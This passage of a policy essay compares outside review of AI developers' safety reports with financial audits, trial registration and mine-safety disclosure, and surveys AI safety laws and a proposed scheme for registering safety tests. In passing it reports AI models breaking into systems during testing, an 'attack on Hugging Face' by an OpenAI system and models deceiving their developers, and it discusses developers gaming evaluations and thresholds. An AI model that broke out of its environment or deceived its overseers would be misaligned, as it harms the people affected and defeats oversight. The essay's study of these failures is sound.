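AI evaluators could copy the repeat visits fairly easily, because they can put the same questions to the same version of a model a month later, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can test frontier models well, while the trial had 42 audit firms in its first year. Reviewers would also need to confirm that they were testing the version on sale. The Indian plants knew when their auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day. Meta similarly entered a special version of Llama 4 on a leaderboard.

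Honest reports might also change an AI developer's behaviour less than they changed the Indian plants' behaviour. In the year before the trial, the Indian regulator had cut off electricity or water at about one plant in ten. If neither regulators nor investors punish an AI developer for a bad result, it may publish the result and carry on.

### Who reviews AI developers today

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains detailed rules for outside review of its risk reports. The table compares them with a financial audit and the Indian trial.

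| | Audit of a listed company | Indian trial | Review of Anthropic's risk reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the reviewer | A committee of the company's board | Researchers, at random | Anthropic, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who pays | The company | A central fund | The review rules do not specify |
| What the reviewer can examine | Contracts, invoices, bank records | Chimneys and wastewater | The report with almost no redactions, and answers to some questions |
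| Who writes the findings | The auditor | The auditor | The reviewer, who must leave out confidential details |
| Who can read them | Everyone | The plant and the regulator | Everyone, except that reviews requested by the Trust may be private |
| Who checks the reviewer | The PCAOB | Engineering colleges | No inspector |

The rules on independence are fairly strong. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers can publish their criticisms, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This is an improvement, because in 2025 none of the twelve companies in the study of safety frameworks had promised to let evaluators report without suppression. However, the policy rules out reviewers whose success depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so an evaluator that earned 80% of its income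 from AI developers might still qualify, even though it would have a reason to avoid offending them.

The larger weakness is that the rules give reviewers the risk report but do not entitle them to the records behind it. A financial auditor who read only the annual report and asked some questions could not give an opinion on the accounts. Reviewers can notice a weak argument, but they would have trouble discovering whether Anthropic had run a test three times and reported only the best result.

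Anthropic is required to commission a full review only when a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic made harder to reach in July, and the report's redactions hide something important. The Trust can request a review at other times. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's procedures, but not whether the results were good. Anthropic could pass this check after weakening a promise, as long as it kept the weaker version.

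Outside reviews could also finish too late for investors. Reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic priced its shares 23 days after its public filing. A reviewer who received a risk report on the day of the filing and took the full 30 days would have finished a week after the sale. It would help if reviews were finished before the board and the Trust considered the report, as Anthropic hopes they eventually will be.

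Investigations after an incident can go deeper, as METR and Redwood's did after the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI chose which week they examined. A plant could similarly influence an audit by choosing the days on which its auditor took readings.

Taxpayers fund government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, so they do not depend on developers for income, and a developer cannot replace them with a more lenient competitor. They still need developers to grant them access voluntarily, unless the law requires it.

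Evaluators who work inside a company, as Anthropic has promised to allow, could see much more than reviewers who read only the published report. For example, they could notice when managers moved staff away from safety or cancelled a test.

Evaluators who work inside a developer may also become too close to it. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The usual remedy is regular rotation, which three former SEC chairmen unsuccessfully argued for requiring when Congress was debating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Rotation is unlikely to be enough, because the old system in Gujarat had a three-year limit and still produced mostly useless reports. The results of the trial there are more hopeful, because the same audit firms became more honest as soon as their incentives changed. Changing the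 incentives of evaluators inside a developer would mean paying them from a fund that the developer does not control and having another organisation occasionally repeat their tests.

Anthropic's own staff are another check. Some can read the full risk reports, and the policy rules out contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But many employees own shares they cannot yet sell, a financial interest that Anthropic would not accept in an outside reviewer.

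### Auditing without an agreed standard of safety

Financial auditors apply accounting rules, but AI developers do not agree on how safe a model should be. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Critics could reasonably object that, without an agreed standard, an audit would only lend authority to the auditor's personal opinion.

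That objection applies to some questions much more than others. An auditor does not need a theory of safety to check whether a developer ran a test as it described.

| Check of fact | Judgment of adequacy |
| --- | --- |
| Did the developer test the version it released? | Would the test reveal what a skilled attacker could do? |
| Does the system card include every test the developer ran? | Did the developer run the right tests? |
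| Did the model score below the developer's threshold? | Is the threshold low enough? |
| Were the safeguards switched on when the model was released? | Are the safeguards strong enough? |

Suppose a system card reports that a model refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests. An auditor could pick 100 of the 980 refusals at random and read them. If 8 of them contained useful help, then about 78 of the 980 probably did, and the true refusal rate was around 90%. The auditor could report this without deciding whether 90% is good enough. Because people might disagree about what counts as useful help, the developer could publish its grading rules beforehand for the auditor to apply.

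Such checks would have caught or prevented several of the problems in 2025 and 2026. An auditor could have seen that Meta's leaderboard score came from a version it did not release. Checking that test environments were sealed off from the internet might have prevented the break-ins by Anthropic's models. For a company selling shares, the most valuable check is probably whether it has listed every test it ran. An auditor could confirm how many tests were left out, even if their results have to stay secret.

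Financial audits also involve judgment, since they cover estimates such as bad-debt allowances. They are still useful because auditors can at least check whether the customers exist.

A factual audit could still make things worse if readers took "audited" to mean "safe". It could also encourage developers to choose easy tests and report the results perfectly. Somebody therefore also has to judge adequacy. Where there is no standard for doing so, several reviewers who publish their disagreements would be more informative than one who signs a certificate. Under its own rules, Anthropic already asks reviewers where they disagree with its main claims and why.

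Anthropic's policy also proposes a more ambitious arrangement, in which third parties would decide which developers have to make a case for the safety of their models and whether each case is good enough. Until governments set this up, standards bodies and auditors could do it through voluntary schemes. The danger is that developers would choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. A developer about to sell shares would have a particularly strong reason to choose a lenient one. It could avoid suspicion of doing so by letting someone else assign the auditor and by paying the fee into a common fund before anyone knows the result.

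## Required measures and reporting formats

Auditors can check a report more easily if a rule sets its contents in advance. Without such a rule, a company can choose its measures after seeing the results. Three American rules limited this choice for profit figures, medical trials and mine safety, and researchers have studied what happened after each.

### Reconciling a company's own profit figure

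Many companies publish their own measure of profit alongside the one that accounting standards require. Suppose a company's standard profit is $60 million, after costs of $30 million for closing a factory and $20 million for shares it gave to employees. It leaves out both costs and announces an "adjusted" profit of $110 million. HKUST (2010) notes that managers say such figures give a better idea of lasting earnings. But managers can also use these figures to hide ordinary costs.

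Since March 2003, an SEC rule called Regulation G has made companies reconcile their own figure to the nearest standard one:

| | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Adjusted profit | 110 |
| Factory closure | −30 |
| Shares for employees | −20 |
| Standard profit | 60 |

A reader who thinks employees' shares are an ordinary cost can now work out a profit of $90 million.

Heflin and Hsu (2008), in *The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures*, compared profit figures from before and after the rule. After the rule, companies left out costs slightly less often and in smaller amounts, and their figures were slightly less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. But share prices also responded less to the gap between profit and forecast, which may mean companies dropped some useful adjustments along with the misleading ones.

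The main weakness is that the rule applied to nearly all listed American companies at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the accounting scandals before it could have had the same effects. Heflin and Hsu also used a data service's profit figures, which did not always match what the companies had announced.

AI developers have started to publish their own measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Regular figures on computing power could reveal a shift from safety to products that outsiders would otherwise miss. No standard measure exists to reconcile these figures to, but a developer could still reconcile each year's figures to the previous year's.

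### Declaring the main outcome before a trial

If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any single outcome, a trial that measures ten unrelated outcomes has a 22% chance of finding an apparent benefit on at least one. Researchers can then present that outcome as the purpose of the trial. A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers name their main outcome in advance.

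*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

| Effect on the main outcome | Published before 2000, none registered in advance | Published in 2000 or later, all registered in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
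| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after the trial, almost half of these trials could have reported a success, which is not far below the earlier rate.

However, Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. Every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a treatment to add further benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

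Other evidence is mixed. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ prospective registration policy* found favourable results in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones, but only 35 of the trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug at least as often as unregistered ones. This may be because researchers were quicker to register trials they expected to go well.

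### Putting safety records in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in those reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. For each mine, companies must list safety violations, pending legal cases and total penalties, even penalties they are contesting, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not. In a 2016 version of their study, inspectors' citations and injuries each fell by about 11% at the mines with SEC-filing owners, relative to the other mines. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a version covering 151 SEC-registered owners, in which injuries fell by 13%. The mines also became less productive.

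Investors apparently paid more attention to the records once companies had to report them to the SEC. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems*, found that share prices fell 0.39% on average when companies disclosed an imminent-danger order.

The comparison is less reliable if something else affected the two groups differently. Congress passed the Act a few months after an explosion at Upper Big Branch, a mine owned by a listed company, killed 29 people. Other listed owners might have improved safety after the disaster even without the Act. Mines also report their own injuries, so some owners may have underreported them, but this would not explain why inspectors issued fewer citations.

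A similar rule would cost AI developers fairly little, because they already publish much of the information. It could have required Anthropic to disclose in its prospectus that it had judged its models' behaviour in the break-ins to be misaligned.

### Clustering just above a required figure

Unlike these three rules, a Chinese rule set a number that companies had to reach, and it affected the profits they reported. From 1996 to 1998, a listed company could apply to issue more shares only if its return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' capital) had been at least 10% in each of the previous three years.

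Suppose a company has 500 million yuan of equity and a profit of 48 million, a return of 9.6%. It needs only another 2 million yuan to reach the 10% required to qualify, so it has a strong reason to find an accounting adjustment or sell an asset at a gain. A company with a profit of 20 million is too far below the threshold to close the gap this way, and one with 80 million already qualifies.

Chen and Yuan (2004) found a heavy concentration of companies just above 10% in *Earnings management and capital resource allocation*. In *Market consequences of earnings management in response to security regulations in China*, Haw, Qi and colleagues (2005) reported that the proportion between 10% and 11% was about three times as high as in 1994 and 1995, although the economy was getting worse.

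This is good evidence that companies aimed for the 10% threshold, but it does not identify which ones manipulated their accounts. Some may have reached it by running their business better. A regulator has to examine how each company reached 10% to tell them apart.

### What AI safety laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

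The table's California column is based mainly on the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the penalty comes from Steptoe. For New York, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the two states' laws, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes what lawmakers dropped.

| | California | New York (from 2027) | European Union |
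| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation that triggers the main duties | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Publication | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments and results with each new frontier model | Same documents | Under the code, summaries where needed to reduce risk; full reports go to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents to the authorities | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
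| False statements | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Similar ban | Fines for giving the Commission misleading information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage the most serious risks; requires an anonymous internal channel | No special protection | General EU whistleblower law applies |
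| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Code normally calls for outside evaluators |

The strictest duties in both states apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. California requires them to follow their own safety frameworks and to publish any important change to a framework, with their reasons, within 30 days. This makes vague promises safer for a developer than specific ones, as is also the case under securities law.

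California's ban on misleading statements is in some ways broader than securities law, because it applies even if nobody lost money on shares. It excludes statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The attorney general enforces the law, and private lawsuits are not allowed. New York does not allow them either, according to IRMI.

The American penalties are tiny compared with what a share offering can raise. A $1 million fine equals about a tenth of a cent on Anthropic's offer price per share. EU fines could reach $2 billion for a company with annual sales of $67 billion, which was Anthropic's annualized rate in the third quarter.

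California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with models that deceive their developers in ways that clearly increase catastrophic risk. The law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

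Even when California's deadline applies, investors may not see the incident report. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and California will publish only anonymous, combined information about them, starting in 2027. Developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally are also confidential. A developer could report a serious incident on time and still sell shares before the public learned of it, unless securities law required disclosure.

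Staff could reveal some of what these reports leave out, but late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of whistleblowers it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who notices a problem outside their own job may not qualify for protection.

California lawmakers dropped a plan to require independent audits starting in 2030. In September 2026, the state passed two laws on AI auditing. They set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a register of auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The laws regulate who may carry out audits but don't seem to require developers to commission one.

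A federal law could still replace the state rules. The Trump administration has promoted a single national law, but in November Ziosi described the federal government as still working through the questions SB 53 addresses. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

### Whether AI developers could cluster below a threshold

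Under California's SB 53, developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer could avoid duties like this one by using 0.98 × 10^26 operations instead of 1.02 × 10^26, which would hardly weaken the model. Moving computation to a later stage would not get around the threshold, because the law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers).

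Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. SB 53 may therefore not have required transparency reports for them. This is not evidence that Anthropic avoided the law. Kaplan says most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms, which let developers build stronger models with less computation. Anthropic also promises a system card with each new model family, and staying just below California's threshold would not help it in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower.

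Avoidance would be easier to suspect if many models fell just below 10^26 operations and few just above. Outsiders can't reliably check for this pattern, because developers rarely publish their models' training compute and, according to Kaplan, public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. The pattern would also be harder to detect than it was among listed companies in China, because there are far fewer frontier models.

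A fixed computing threshold can miss dangerous models even if nobody tries to avoid it, because the same amount of computation produces more capable models every year. Starting in January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Capability thresholds avoid this problem but can be gamed in other ways. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan points out that the measure does not cover reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the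 limit, then use reinforcement learning to make the model more capable.

Thresholds for automated research leave even more to judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared 13 days before Anthropic priced its shares. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Investors therefore could not check for themselves how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

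SB 53 also allows redactions, for example to protect trade secrets. Developers must describe and justify any redactions where possible, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Registering safety tests before training ends

AI developers could register their safety tests in advance and later reconcile their results with what they registered. Suppose a developer plans to finish training a model in April and release it in June. In March, it registers 20 safety tests with an independent body. For each test, it states how many times it will run it, how it will grade the answers, and what result would require stronger safeguards. It also promises to test the final version and publish the results by a fixed date. Sensitive details stay sealed, but the public can see how many tests the developer registered.

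The developer then has to report all 20 results in the system card, including failures, or explain why a test did not take place. Because staff may discover a new danger after training ends, the developer can add other tests if it labels them as unregistered.

The card also has to account for every test in the previous one. If that card had 18 tests, the developer might repeat 15 unchanged, grade one differently and drop two, giving its reasons. Four new tests would bring the total to 20. For the test with new grading rules, the developer would have to report the new model's score under both sets:

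| | Dangerous requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| Previous model, old grading | 90% |
| New model, old grading | 91% |
| New model, new grading | 96% |

The new model improved by one point, and the new grading rules added another five. Without the middle row, all six points would seem to come from the model. The new rules might be better, but readers could judge that for themselves.

| Distortion | Would this format catch it? |
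| --- | --- |
| Publishing only the 8 good results out of 12 | Yes, if the developer registered all 12 |
| Reporting the best of several runs | Yes, if someone can check the records |
| Testing a different version from the one on sale | Yes, if an outsider can confirm the version |
| Grading more generously than last year | Yes |
| Holding back bad results until after a share sale | Partly, because buyers could see that results were overdue |
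| Leaving out a test the model would probably fail | Only if it was in the previous card |
| Training the model on questions like those in the test | No |
| Giving testers less time or fewer staff | No, unless the developer has to register these too |
| Inventing a result | No, this requires an audit |

When a company is about to sell shares, the main benefit of registering tests is that buyers can see which results are missing. If a developer had registered 20 tests and published 14 results by the day it priced its shares, buyers could ask about the other six or pay less for the shares. Registration would also cover models that are never released, which system cards often omit.

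The format's biggest weakness is that a developer could try tests on an early version of the model and register only those it expected to go well. Researchers may have done something similar with the cancer drugs. Earlier registration would make this harder, but the developer would know less about which dangers to test for. A regulator could instead require a minimum list of tests. Developers might then train their models to score just above the required level, as the Chinese companies did with their profits, so outsiders would need to keep some of the questions secret.

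Registration would have exposed Meta's use of a special version of Llama 4 if Meta had promised to test the version it released. It probably would not have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, because the company had no test for that kind of misbehaviour and so had nothing to register. Investors would also learn nothing from the format about incidents outside the registered tests.

A reporting requirement would also have drawbacks. Competitors could learn when a new model was coming, and a failed test might look alarming even if the developer fixed the problem before release. Staff would have to keep running old tests that had become too easy to be useful, at least until the developer explained why it was dropping them.

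A developer could adopt registration without a new law by adding it to its published safety framework. California's SB 53 would then require a large developer to follow it for its frontier models. If the developer dropped registration shortly before a share sale, it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but the sale might be over by then.
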